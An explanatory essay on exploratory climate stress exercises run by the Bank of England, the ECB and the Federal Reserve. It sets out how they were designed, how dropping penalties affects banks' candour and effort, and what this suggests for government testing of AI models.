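# Exploratory tests without penalties as a stage before binding AI evaluation rules

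## What an exploratory exercise is and why it is compared with AI testing

An exploratory exercise is a test that a public authority runs to learn about a risk, and about how well firms can assess it, without attaching a penalty or a capital requirement to the result. Financial supervisors use the format for risks they cannot yet measure well. Climate change is the best documented example. Between 2021 and 2024, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the US Federal Reserve each had large banks report how hypothetical climate futures would affect their loans. Under a binding regime, by contrast, a firm must take a test, or must act on its results, and faces legal sanctions if it does not. Governments that test AI models have to decide which of the two approaches to use, and in what order.

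### How an ordinary stress test works

A bank supervisor is a public authority that oversees individual banks. Its staff read the banks' accounts, question their managers and can order changes. The ECB supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks in the United Kingdom. In the United States, the Federal Reserve shares the job with other agencies.

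Much of the work concerns capital. *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study that the law professor Kathryn Judge wrote for Microsoft, describes capital as the equity a bank uses to fund its operations. Suppose a bank has lent out £100, of which £92 came from depositors and £8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay £5, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay £10, the bank can no longer repay its depositors in full. A capital requirement is the minimum amount of its own funds that a bank must hold to absorb losses. Supervisors usually state it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. They also set buffers on top of the minimum, and a bank may run down these buffers in bad times.

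Stress tests estimate how a firm would fare under a specified adverse scenario, which helps supervisors decide how large the buffers should be. A scenario is a hypothetical course of events that every participant must assess, not a forecast. For the June 2026 test by the Federal Reserve (2026), staff wrote a scenario in which US unemployment climbs 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall 30% and share prices fall 58%. They ran the scenario and data from 32 large banks through the Federal Reserve's own models, which projected losses of nearly $708 billion. After those losses and the income the banks would still earn, their combined ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets falls from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, which is above the regulatory minimum of 4.5%.

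In most years the Federal Reserve then uses each bank's result to set its "stress capital buffer". A bank with heavier projected losses has to carry a bigger one, as Emirates 24/7 explained in *What are the Fed’s bank stress tests and what’s new this year?* (2026). In 2026 the results had no such consequences, even though the test dates back to 2009. The Federal Reserve was reconsidering its models and had put them out for public comment, and in February its board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027.

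The British version is less mechanical. Under the Bank of England's November 2024 statement of approach, officials compare the low point of each bank's capital ratio with a "hurdle rate", the level they expect the bank to maintain throughout the scenario. A bank that falls below it may have to raise capital. The PRA can also increase a single bank's buffer, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee can increase one that applies to all banks. Both also weigh other evidence, so the test result alone does not determine the size of either buffer.

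US regulators ran the first of these tests in early 2009, during the financial crisis. Judge argues that the regulators could be rigorous because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that did badly and could not raise money elsewhere. The Bank of England has tested major banks together since 2014. Its 2015 framework paired an annual capital test with an exploratory one every other year. Three exploratory rounds followed. The first covered low interest rates and competition in retail banking, the second a severe liquidity squeeze, and the third climate. The capital test moved to every other year from 2025. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to invite comment on its scenarios and models each year, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment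 on scenarios*.

### What an exploratory exercise leaves out

In an exploratory exercise, participants still receive a common scenario, gather data and estimate losses, but nobody takes the last step of calculating a buffer from those losses. The aim is to find out roughly how large a risk is and whether banks can measure it at all, rather than whether a bank has enough capital, as in an ordinary test.

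*Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021), the Bank of England's plan for its Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES), lists how the exercise differed from the annual capital test. It had three scenarios of 30 years each, put insurers through the same scenarios as banks, included direct climate variables alongside the economic ones, and called for modelling methods new to the firms.

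The names are a poor guide. The Bank of England described the CBES as an exploratory exercise "as opposed to a stress test". The ECB called its own exercise a climate risk stress test, and used it to discharge its legal duty to stress-test banks every year. The Federal Reserve avoided the term and ran a "pilot climate scenario analysis". What the three had in common was a written assurance about capital, which each institution gave at the outset:

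- The Bank of England, in June 2021: "The exercise will not be used by the Bank to set capital requirements".
- The ECB (2022), at the launch in January 2022: "this is not a pass or fail exercise", with "No direct capital impact on banks".
- The Federal Reserve (2022), in September 2022: "there will be no capital or supervisory implications from the pilot".

### Degrees of "no consequences"

These assurances differ, and an authority can give any one of them without the others. It can promise that the results will not change firms' capital, that they will not count when supervisors judge a firm, or that it will not publish individual firms' results, so that investors and journalists cannot punish firms instead.

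| Exercise | Effect on capital | Effect on supervision | Firm-level results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, CBES, 2021–22 | None | Yes: feedback to each firm, and findings inform supervisory policy | Unpublished |
| ECB, 2022 | None directly, but a possible indirect effect | Yes: findings enter the yearly assessment of each bank | Unpublished |
| Federal Reserve, 2023–24 | None | None, according to the Federal Reserve | Unpublished |

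Only the publication column is the same for every exercise, and it differs from ordinary practice in capital tests, where both the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve publish results for each bank. The Bank of England has since said that how much detail it discloses from an exploratory exercise will depend partly on how novel the risk is and how uncertain the projections are.

The ECB made the narrowest promise. European supervisors judge each bank once a year in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), which produces, among other things, a binding, bank-specific capital requirement known as Pillar 2. The ECB's report on the results, *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022), said that findings would feed into the SREP "in an indirect and qualitative way only". It ruled out any quantitative effect on Pillar 2 *guidance*, a recommended cushion on top of the binding requirements.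 But the ECB's *FAQs for the 2022 climate risk stress test* acknowledge that results "could have an indirect effect on Pillar 2 capital requirements through SREP scores". Outsiders could not easily trace any such effect, because supervisors do not give climate risk its own SREP score.

The Bank of England's approach was in between. It did not use the exercise to set capital requirements, but it told firms that their submissions might shape the PRA's supervisory policy and guide further work between firms and their supervisors. One stated aim of the CBES was to help firms manage climate risk in line with a supervisory expectation the PRA had issued in 2019 (SS3/19). A supervisory expectation is a published statement of what a supervisor wants firms to do. It is weaker than a rule, but supervisors use it to judge firms. A bank that submitted poor work therefore faced no capital charge, but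 its supervisor could judge the work against a published standard.

The Federal Reserve went furthest, ruling out both supervisory and capital consequences. It is unclear how fully it can keep this promise, since it supervises the same six banks whose analysis its staff reviewed. Even so, its approach differed greatly from that of the ECB, which expected banks to act on the individual feedback it gave them.

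### Why climate risk was hard to measure

One practical reason the central banks held back was the long horizon. The Federal Reserve's 2026 capital test projects nine quarters ahead, while the CBES scenarios ran from 2021 to 2050. Even 30 years was too short to include the worst physical damage, so the Bank of England took conditions that might arise between 2050 and 2080 and moved them forward into the scenario with no new climate policy. A long horizon also makes a loss hard to translate into capital. A bank can absorb a loss out of profits if it is spread over three decades, but the same loss over two years might cause it to fail. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) acknowledges that more clustered losses would do more harm and that the real timing was unknown.

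The banks also lacked relevant historical data. Banks estimate credit losses with models fitted to past defaults, and no past default happened in an economy with the carbon prices of the CBES, which in one scenario rise from about $30 a tonne to just under $900 in the UK and EU. According to the Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024), most of its six participants adjusted the inputs to their existing credit models but didn't change the models. This assumes, as some of the banks acknowledged, that old relationships, such as the one between a company's costs and its chance of default, will hold when both the climate and the economy change. Many bought models from outside vendors, which they struggled to check because there was little historical data and the vendors didn't disclose how the models worked. Ordinary stress tests have a milder version of this problem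 because severe recessions are also rare, but supervisors have at least a few to learn from.

Banks also had data gaps, meaning they lacked information about their customers that they needed to assess risks. Participants in the Federal Reserve's exercise reported gaps on the location, age and construction materials of the buildings securing their loans, on the insurance covering those buildings, and on borrowers' emissions. Banks fill such gaps with proxies, which are estimates used in place of the missing data, such as a sector average in place of one company's emissions. The ECB found that banks reported different emissions for the same companies because they had used different estimation methods or data providers.

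All of this makes the method immature, meaning that competent teams get widely different results when they apply it to the same case. The clearest evidence comes from the CBES, in which the Bank of England could compare several firms' loss estimates for the same corporate customers. The most conservative estimates were on average around ten times higher than the least conservative. If the Bank had converted those estimates into capital requirements, the requirements would have depended largely on each firm's choice of model, and the firm with the most cautious analysts would have had to hold the most capital.

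The Bank of England later distinguished "capability gaps" from "regime gaps" in a 2023 report on climate risk and capital rules. Capability gaps are shortcomings in how firms identify, measure and manage climate risk. Regime gaps are shortcomings in the capital framework, which the Bank thought would need a more forward-looking approach for climate than for many other risks. The Bank made capability gaps its short-term priority.

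The campaign group Positive Money objected to that order when the CBES began, telling Insurance Journal (2021) that the Bank was undermining its duty to protect financial stability by delaying climate capital rules. The objection has some force, because leaving climate out of the capital requirement sets the amount for climate risk at zero. A tenfold spread in estimates is a good reason to distrust any particular figure, but it does not show that zero is right. The spread does mean that supervisors could not take a bank's own estimate at face value, and in 2021 they had no well-tested estimate of their own to use instead.

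### The comparison with AI testing

Governments that test AI face a similar choice. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, and public bodies now run such tests on the most capable models with methods that are still changing. Governments can attach legal consequences to the results now and risk writing a disputed measure into law, or learn first and risk the delay that Positive Money complained of. Judge wrote her account of bank stress tests for a Microsoft series on what AI testing can learn from other fields. The Bank of England has named the adoption of AI as a possible subject for a future exploratory exercise, although that exercise would examine the financial system's exposure to AI and not the models. The comparison is imperfect because the climate exercises were added to an existing binding regime, in which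 banks held capital against ordinary losses and answered to supervisors who knew their finances. A government that starts with exploratory tests of AI developers may have much less regulation and supervision to rely on if the learning takes longer than the risk allows.

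## How an exercise is run, from scenario to published result

The CBES took almost two and a half years from first paper to final results. The Bank of England published a discussion paper in December 2019 and announced its timetable in November 2020. According to its *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021), the Bank circulated draft forms in February 2021, took firms' comments until mid-March and published final versions in April, so that firms could prepare before they saw the finished scenarios. It released the scenarios at the launch on 8 June, and firms' first answers were due on 13 October. A second, shorter round followed in February 2022, and the Bank published the results in May.

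### Participants

Eighteen institutions took part, counting the Lloyd's of London insurance market as one. Seven were banks or building societies: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds Banking Group, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK and Standard Chartered. According to the Bank of England, these seven accounted for around 70% of UK bank lending to UK households and businesses. The life insurers held about 65% of their market by assets, and the UK general insurers, which cover things like homes and cars, collected about 60% of premiums in theirs. Ten syndicates, the groups that underwrite risks at Lloyd's of London, represented the Lloyd's market. Because British finance is so concentrated, the Bank could cover most of it with this few participants.

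At the launch, the Bank of England (2021) said it was testing banks and insurers together for the first time to capture the interactions between them. Flooding is the clearest case, because a bank that lends against a house near a river relies on the owner having insurance. If insurers withdraw cover, the house loses value and the owner may struggle to remortgage. In the hottest scenario, banks followed the Bank's guidance and assumed that insurance coverage would fall from 95% of households to 90%. A test of banks alone could not have checked this assumption against the insurers' answers, which pointed to a slightly larger drop, since around 7% of the households they covered might have to go without.

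### The three scenarios

Climate change threatens lenders and insurers in two ways. Transition risk comes from the move away from fossil fuels, for example when a carbon tax makes a steelmaker unprofitable. Physical risk comes from the warming itself, through floods, storms, heat and rising seas. The Bank wrote three scenarios that combine the two in different proportions:

- In early action, governments tighten climate policy gradually from 2021 and global carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around 2050. Warming stands at 1.8°C at the end of the scenario, and the drag on growth fades in the second half.
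- In late action, governments do nothing new until 2031. The carbon price then climbs from $30 a tonne to more than $1,000 by 2050. The UK falls into recession and unemployment rises to 8.5%.
- In no additional action, governments introduce no new policies at all. Warming reaches 3.3°C by 2050, UK winter rainfall is about a quarter higher than in the late 20th century, and the sea around the UK is about 0.4 metres higher.

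The Bank assumed the same amount of warming in its early-action and late-action scenarios, so any difference in losses between them had to come from the timing and abruptness of policy. It did this although it thought a delay would make a higher peak more likely. For the scenario with no additional action, it used the 90th percentile of projected warming under unchanged policy, partly because the scenario omits war and mass migration, which nobody knew how to model.

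Most of the scenario data came from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors that publishes climate scenarios for common use. The Bank added further variables, including the path of output in 59 sectors of the UK economy. Firms still had to find much of the data themselves. The Bank supplied summary figures on rainfall, temperature and similar variables for only eight places, so a bank with large loans in India, for example, had to find its own figures for that country. Firms could use their own climate data if it fitted the Bank's warming levels and matched at least three of its main benchmark figures. Firms' results could therefore differ partly because their climate data differed.

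### What firms had to submit

Each firm returned a written questionnaire and a set of spreadsheets, which the Bank called data templates. In the spreadsheets, banks reported their cumulative provisions, the money they would have set aside by a given date for loans that borrowers were unlikely to repay in full. They generally gave these figures at five-year intervals up to 2050. Insurers reported changes in the value of their investments and in the claims they expected to pay.

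The questionnaire covered how a firm had reached its figures, what it would do in each scenario, how it currently managed climate risk, and what data it lacked. The Bank of England also asked which committees had approved the answers, what senior managers had challenged and what had changed as a result, and it requested the relevant board papers. It sought this detail even though the exercise had no pass mark, because one of its aims was to make boards think about climate over the long term. Firms had to be confident in their models' output, but the Bank expected less validation, the checking of whether a model works as intended, than in an ordinary capital test.

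### Why balance sheets were frozen

For the main loss estimates, firms had to assume that their balance sheets would stay as they were at the end of 2020. Suppose a bank had a £10 million loan to an oil refiner with five years left to run. In reality, the bank could decline to renew it in 2025. Under the Bank's rule, the loan still had five years left in 2025, in 2035 and in 2050, so the estimated losses depended on the 2050 carbon price even though the bank had decided to lend three decades earlier. Firms also had to exclude ordinary growth in things like house prices and company profits, because 30 years of normal house-price growth would have made most mortgages look safe in any climate scenario.

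This rule isolates the effect of the shock. If one bank projects larger losses than another, the difference cannot come from how optimistic each was about its own future decisions. The Bank of England also found the results easier to interpret, but acknowledged that the rule had probably raised projected losses, because any firm would change its business over 30 years. The rule suits general insurers least, since their contracts typically last a year or two and they can soon raise prices.

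A less obvious distortion works in the opposite direction, making losses late in the scenario look too low. When a borrower defaulted, the lender kept the bad loan on its books and did not replace it with a new one. Weak borrowers tend to default first, so the remaining pool gets smaller and stronger. The Bank warned in advance that the method would be less useful for comparing periods within a scenario. The method works better for comparing scenarios, and it tests what firms hold today rather than estimating what they would actually lose by 2050.

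Borrowers can adapt too, but under the Bank's rules a bank could count a company's plan to cut emissions only if the company was already carrying it out and was highly likely to finish. The key technology had to be in use by the end of 2020, and a public statement of intent was not enough.

Firms described their reactions in separate forms, choosing from a menu of actions such as lending less to an industry or charging more. For these forms, they had to plan as if the scenario were unfolding in real time, without knowing what came next. Most relied on the net-zero plans they had already published, even in the scenario where governments never push for net zero.

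### Analysing large borrowers one at a time

Banks and life insurers had to study at least their 100 largest corporate customers individually, where their exposure exceeded £10 million. The Bank encouraged them to go further and to speak to the companies directly. For the rest of their corporate portfolios, they could use the sector-level output figures.

The extra work is worthwhile because sector averages can mislead. In the scenario for electricity supply, for example, generation starts out mostly fossil-fuelled and gradually includes more renewables, so the sector's output may hold up while a gas-fired power station goes out of business. To assess how an individual company would fare, an analyst has to look at its costs, sites, suppliers and plans. Some banks sent customers surveys with the known answers already filled in, and had credit experts review the models' results. The Bank of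 England listed both among its examples of good practice.

The detailed work took time, and its quality fell beyond the largest companies. Some banks extrapolated from their big customers to smaller companies, so any weakness in the first set of estimates carried over into the second. But the detailed work also revealed the tenfold spread in loss estimates, because about a fifth of the banks' most significant corporate exposures were to companies that at least one other participant also lent to.

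### What the Bank left out

The Bank excluded trading losses, which are losses on the bonds, shares and other instruments that banks buy and sell. A trading portfolio can change completely within weeks, so a snapshot from December 2020 is of little use for estimating losses in 2040. The Bank also wanted banks to concentrate on their loans. It later conceded that trading losses could be material, as could the effect on life insurers of changes in death rates caused by climate change.

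The CBES also did not try to estimate the full effect on firms' income and capital, and it asked for only rough projections of banks' risk-weighted assets. A bank's capital ratio depends on all of these, so the CBES could not have produced that ratio, the key measure in an ordinary stress test, whatever the Bank had promised about capital requirements.

### Checks, the second round and publication

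After firms submitted their answers, Bank staff tested how much the results depended on method. They ran every life insurer's investments through the same calculation and found that differences in what the insurers owned explained only part of the spread in their results. Staff also reworked some estimates with more cautious assumptions, which gave much larger losses for UK flood and storm insurance. The Bank published such figures as illustrations alongside the firms' own totals.

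The Bank of England had kept open the option of a second round, and used it to ask about behaviour. In the first round, each firm had planned as if it were acting alone. The Bank now told firms to assume that their competitors were doing the same things, and separately that their losses would be twice as high as first projected. Under the first assumption, banks recognised that they might not be able to cut off smaller borrowers without making them insolvent, because no other lender would step in. Under the second, firms said they would act faster, but the amount of carbon-intensive business they planned to shed barely changed. The extra round delayed publication by some months, but a single round could not have produced these answers because the new questions depended on what firms had said in the first.

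The published report gave totals by scenario, ranges across firms, the worst-hit industries and examples of good practice that did not name the firms. Each firm received private feedback on the quality of its work. In 2021 the Bank said it would consider publishing its assessments of how well individual firms analysed their large borrowers, but it did not publish them.

### How the ECB and the Federal Reserve varied the design

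Both central banks kept the basic arrangement but made different choices about almost everything else.

| | CBES | ECB, 2022 | Federal Reserve, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 banks, 10 insurers and Lloyd's | 104 banks, of which 41 made projections | 6 banks |
| Starting point | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
| Length of scenarios | 30 years | 1, 3 and 30 years | 1 and 10 years |
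| Balance sheet | Fixed | Fixed, except over 30 years | Fixed |
| Trading losses | Left out | Partly included | Left out |

The ECB divided its exercise into three modules of increasing difficulty. The first was a questionnaire about how banks tested themselves for climate risk, and the ECB scored the answers from 1 to 4. In the second, banks reported how much of their income came from 22 industries responsible for around 90% of Europe's direct greenhouse gas emissions, and the emissions of their 15 largest corporate borrowers in each industry. All 104 banks completed these two modules, which required no forecasts. The third required loss projections, and the ECB limited it to 41 banks because the others were less prepared.

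This allowed the ECB to survey a whole sector without requiring calculations that many banks could not do. However, it gave a narrower view of losses, because the projections came from the more advanced banks and the loans and investments in scope made up only about a third of those banks' total exposures.

The ECB also relied less on long horizons. In one of its scenarios, severe floods hit all of Europe on 1 January 2022, and home prices fell 45% in the most flood-prone districts and 4% in the safest. Another scenario started a heatwave on the same day. The ECB acknowledged that the date was odd for a heatwave, but it let banks start from their year-end accounts. In a third scenario, the carbon price rose sharply within three years. Banks revalued some of their traded bonds and shares as if that shock had happened all at once, which avoided the problem that had led the Bank of England to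 exclude trading.

For the 30-year projections, by contrast, the ECB let banks change their lending as the scenario went on. This is more realistic than holding balance sheets fixed, but it mixes each bank's exposure with its optimism about its own plans. The ECB advised readers to treat the projections as a sign of direction and not as a robust measure.

The ECB's checks ran from March to June 2022. Supervisors compared each bank with its peers, went through three cycles of questions, and required some banks to change their inputs. But the checks were less intrusive than in a regular capital test, and supervisors added no "overlays", which are adjustments to a bank's own figures. The ECB said its estimate of total losses understated the risk partly because there were no overlays.

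The Federal Reserve worked with Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. For each loan in scope, it wanted two main numbers, the probability that the borrower defaults and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. Multiplying them gives the expected loss rate. If a borrower has a 2% chance of default and the bank would then lose 40% of the loan, the expected loss is 0.8%, or $8,000 on a $1 million loan. The Federal Reserve made no independent estimates.

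Its physical risk module covered home loans and commercial property loans over a single year. Every bank had to model a severe hurricane in the US Northeast under the climate of 2050, in three versions. The first assumed damage with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. The second assumed higher emissions and damage with a 0.5% chance. The third repeated the second but removed all insurance. Each bank then modelled the same three versions for a hazard and region it chose.

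The transition risk module covered loans to companies and on commercial property over ten years. It compared a scenario in which current policies continue with one in which the world reaches net zero by 2050. Most of the banks considered both scenarios too orderly to count as stress and saw little difference between them within a decade. A 30-year horizon would have given the scenarios more time to diverge, but it is harder to model.

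The Federal Reserve also let banks use models that had not been through full validation, unless they relied on the same models in their normal business. Banks could therefore try out new tools without months of internal approval, but some of the numbers came from models nobody had thoroughly checked.

### Common methods or free choice

The Federal Reserve concluded from its pilot that an authority can compare firms' estimates if they all work from the same storm path, wind speed and sea level, but that a standard scenario may miss the risks that matter most to a particular firm. For example, a bank whose mortgages are mostly in Florida learns little from a hurricane in New England. Tight rules on methods and data also make answers comparable, but they can hide risks peculiar to one firm and discourage it from developing better approaches.

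The Federal Reserve's pilot was meant to combine a shock common to all the banks with one that each bank chose. But the common shock, a hurricane, differed considerably between banks because the Federal Reserve fixed only its region and severity and left the path, wind speed and rainfall to them. Some banks picked a storm from thousands simulated by a vendor's software, while others shifted the tracks of real hurricanes over areas where they had many loans. In some cases, a bank modelled only the flood damage and added an allowance for wind. When two banks reported different default rates, the difference could have come from their loans, their storms or their models, and there was no way to tell which from the rates alone.

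The other half of the module revealed more about how banks saw their own risks. Most estimated the damage to properties they had lent against in several parts of the country and picked the worst combination of hazard and region, which was hurricanes, flooding or wildfires in the Southeast or Southwest.

The Bank of England had also deliberately given firms freedom in their modelling, and concluded that this had improved their risk management and exposed gaps in data and models. The Bank was assessing its own exercise, however, and no comparison group worked under stricter rules. Freedom makes sense when nobody knows the right method, because a prescribed one might make every firm wrong in the same way. The common calculation that the Bank ran for life insurers partly resolves the trade-off. Firms choose their own methods, and the authority then applies one simple method to all of them to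 see how much of the difference between their results comes from modelling. This requires a usable model and enough data from the firms.

For all their differences, the three exercises share a sequence:

- What goes in: one or more scenarios, each firm's balance sheet on a set date, standard forms, and rules on what firms may assume about their own and their customers' reactions.
- What the firm does: it extends the scenarios to its own customers and regions, fills gaps in its data, estimates the effects with its own or purchased models, and explains its methods.
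- What the authority does: it compares the answers, questions the firms about them and, where it has the means, reruns some of the estimates or asks follow-up questions.
- What comes out: a public report without firm-level results, a list of weaknesses in data and models, and, in the British and European exercises, private feedback to each firm.

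## What removing the consequences does to firms' answers

A supervisor who wants a list of weaknesses in firms' data and models needs firms to look for those weaknesses and then admit them. Removing the penalty makes firms more willing to admit weaknesses but less willing to look for them. A bank that faces no capital charge has less to lose by telling its supervisor that it doesn't know where its borrowers' buildings are, but it also has less reason to pay a team for several months to look for other weaknesses.

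### A small model of candour and effort

Suppose a firm knows of one weakness in its risk models. If it reports the weakness, the authority's feedback helps to fix it, which is worth *b* to the firm. But there is a chance *s* that the authority will act against the firm in response, for instance by raising its capital requirement, which would cost the firm *K*. The firm therefore reports only if *b* is larger than the expected cost of reporting, *s* × *K*. Finding further weaknesses takes thorough work, which costs *c*, so the firm does it only if it gains more than *c*.

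Suppose *b* = 2, *K* = 10 and *c* = 3, in any unit of money. In a test with consequences, where *s* = 0.3, reporting a weakness has an expected cost of 3 and the feedback is worth only 2, so the firm conceals it. In an exploratory exercise, where *s* = 0, reporting costs nothing, so the firm reports the weakness. But if finding one more weakness would take thorough work costing 3, and feedback on it would again be worth 2, the firm doesn't do the work. The authority then receives an honest but incomplete submission.

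In this example the firm stays silent until *s* falls below 0.2, and then it answers candidly. The authority has to convince the firm that action is unlikely, but it doesn't have to rule action out completely.

Firms work hard on a binding test because sloppy submissions have their own consequences, such as supervisors rejecting the figures or substituting harsher ones. The threat of action against weaknesses is not enough by itself. At *s* = 0.3 the firm would conceal a second weakness as well, so it would get no feedback on it and has no reason to look for it. An authority can in principle keep the consequences for sloppy work and drop those for weaknesses. If poor work reduced the firm's expected payoff by just over 1, the firm in the example would do thorough work even at *s* = 0, because getting the feedback and avoiding that loss would together be worth more than 3.

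In the model, nobody catches a firm that conceals. Suppose instead that a firm that conceals has a one-in-four chance of being caught and loses 8 if it is. Concealing then leaves it 2 worse off on average, while reporting at *s* = 0.3 leaves it only 1 worse off, so it reports. Close checking can therefore get firms to report honestly even in a binding test, but only if the authority knows enough to recognise a wrong answer, and it often doesn't when the method is immature.

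### Why a promise about one exercise may not be enough

Economists saw a version of this problem in planned economies. A factory that beat its target this year could expect a higher target next year, so its manager had a reason to hold back. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a manager who weighs a bigger reward now against higher targets later. The resulting tendency to underperform is called the ratchet effect.

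In Weitzman's model, a factory knows in advance how its output will affect its targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought it more realistic that planners don't commit to a rule for setting targets. In their model, a planner who doesn't know whether a factory is highly productive sets a bonus scheme for the first period, then uses the factory's output to design the scheme for the second. Once a factory's output reveals that it is highly productive, the planner tightens the terms until the factory makes no surplus.

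The factory therefore compares what it loses now by pretending to be unproductive with what it keeps later. If pretending costs it 5 in bonuses this year and preserves a surplus next year that is worth 7 today, it pretends, but it would reveal itself if pretending cost 9. When pretending costs little enough, productive and unproductive factories produce the same amount and the planner learns nothing. In a middle range, a productive factory hides only some of the time. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about costs, a larger first-period bonus makes productive factories more likely to reveal themselves, so the planner's best first-period bonus is at least as large as it would be without a second period.

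A supervised bank may have reason to understate both its ability to model flood damage house by house and the losses it expects. Its supervisor may come to expect such modelling every year, and may use large reported losses to justify a capital charge. In the earlier example, if *s* is zero for the current exercise but there is a 25% chance that the bank's answer contributes to a later rule costing it 10, the expected cost is 2.5. This is more than the 2 it gains from feedback, so the bank again stays quiet. An AI developer would be in the same position if it expected a voluntary test to become a condition for releasing models.

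Participants in the CBES had reason to think this way. On the day the Bank of England published the results, Sam Woods, who then ran the PRA, repeated the Bank's promise about capital requirements. But in *Climate capital*, Woods (2022) added that the exercise "clearly sheds light on that debate", and said the response would have been quite different if the results had pointed to a fundamental threat to firms' solvency. He also asked whether firms might need more incentives to build their capabilities. The ECB had acknowledged a possible link to capital from the start.

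The obvious remedy is a longer-lasting promise. In the model of Freixas and colleagues, a planner never does worse by committing, because it can always commit to whatever it would have done anyway. But they say planners rarely commit, for several reasons: firms may not believe the promise, a successor may not feel bound by it, and new information keeps arriving, which makes a full set of commitments hard to write. Bank supervisors have a further reason, because a supervisor who had promised to do nothing would be neglecting the main part of the job if an exercise revealed that a large bank was close to failure.

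It is unclear how much the ratchet effect matters in supervision. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran laboratory experiments on employers and workers and found substantial ratchet effects without labour-market competition, but almost none with it. A bank can't easily change supervisors, so the version without competition is probably the closer match. But a new rule usually covers the whole industry, so one bank's silence protects it only if the others keep quiet too. This would weaken the incentive to stay silent more among a hundred banks than among the seven lenders in the CBES.

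### How banks answer when the results count

There is good evidence that banks skew their answers in their own favor when capital is at stake. In the European Union's regular stress tests, banks use their own models to project losses under a common scenario. The 2016 round is a useful case because it had no pass mark. However, the results still fed into the yearly assessment that sets banks' capital requirements, and the European Banking Authority published them for each bank.

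Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, used the published figures to estimate how each bank's projected losses in the 2014 test responded to growth, inflation and unemployment. They then applied those relationships to the 2016 scenario. The banks whose losses would have risen most under their 2014 models had changed their models in ways that reduced losses the most. If every bank had kept its 2014 model, total projected credit losses would have been around 28% higher.

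The banks that made the largest adjustments had started with models that better predicted the money banks actually set aside for bad loans, so improvements to the models seem unlikely to explain the adjustments. Investors don't seem to have taken the lower projections as a sign of safer lending either. These banks' share prices rose more after the results came out, but so did the cost of insuring against their default, as one would expect if investors foresaw lower capital requirements.

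ECB staff repeated the analysis with confidential data on 85 banks and found the same pattern (Kok, Müller and Pancaro, 2019, *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks’ risk-taking*). It largely held in the figures banks first submitted, before supervisors challenged them. They also pointed out that the method is flawed because it ignores each bank's starting default rates, which affect its later losses. Some of the apparent gaming may therefore be legitimate. Even so, the 2016 test suggests that dropping the pass mark is not enough to make banks candid if capital still depends on their answers.

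There seems to be no matching study of an exploratory exercise, and outsiders would struggle to produce one. The method needs two rounds with results for each bank, but the three climate exercises each ran once and published no firm-level results. An insurer that projects small flood losses may be hiding something or may just have a poor model, and the estimate alone doesn't show which. A supervisor could partly check this by inspecting a sample of firms afterwards and comparing its findings with their reports. To isolate the effect of penalties, it would also need a similar group of firms that had answered the same questions with capital at stake.

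### How hard firms work when the results don't count

Of the three climate exercises, the Federal Reserve's pilot came closest to having no consequences, and there are signs that the banks put less effort into it. Most of the six banks told the Federal Reserve that time constraints, data limitations and the nature of the exercise had kept them from applying their full internal controls, and most said they lacked time for a full audit. Board-level committees and independent risk teams challenged the estimates to varying degrees. Most of the banks had set up working groups for the pilot, some of which were to become permanent and others to disband. This does not prove that the banks tried less hard than they could have, since the timetable was tight and the Federal Reserve had not insisted on full model validation.

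The UK Centre for Greening Finance and Investment, a research centre run by several universities, surveyed CBES participants in 2022 with the Climate Financial Risk Forum, an industry forum that British regulators convene. The forum's *Learning from the 2021/22 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES) Exercise* (2023) draws on 37 survey respondents from 15 of the 18 participating institutions and on 12 interviews. The researchers then checked their interpretation at two workshops in January 2023.

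The answers don't describe firms that treated the exercise as a formality. Two-thirds of respondents rated its difficulty at 8 or more out of 10, where 5 meant about as hard as a routine stress test. All but one said they had brought in outside suppliers. Some firms had even held dry runs beforehand. The reported effects were uneven:

- **Boards and senior managers.** Respondents reported high impacts on awareness and engagement at this level. Only around 20% said climate stress tests had become an integral part of business strategy, though most of the rest said this was under way.
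- **Skills and risk management.** Over 90% agreed that the exercise had improved their firm's technical ability, and a similar share expected the improvement to last. Climate stress tests had been a routine part of risk management for 8% of respondents before the exercise, and more than half called them integral afterwards.
- **Budgets and staff.** Respondents described heavy demands on people, data and models, and just under 20% reported some negative effects from the workload, the deadlines or the timing. The survey gives no figures for spending, so it can't show whether firms raised their budgets or moved staff from other work.
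- **Clients.** Effects on dialogue with clients, and on the data clients provided, were consistently weaker. Banks at one of the workshops said the analysis was too coarse to support those conversations by itself.

The survey is weak evidence about the effect of having no penalties. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in risk functions, and half had led their firm's submission, so many were in effect rating their own project. They answered after the Bank had published a favourable account of what firms had learned, and the researchers thought this had probably influenced them. The survey had no comparison group of firms that had skipped the exercise or taken it with penalties attached. None of the published questions was about whether firms had withheld anything.

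According to the survey report, the CBES might have had a smaller effect without the PRA's 2019 expectations on climate risk. Supervisors could still hold poor work against a firm, so the high effort in the CBES doesn't contradict the model.

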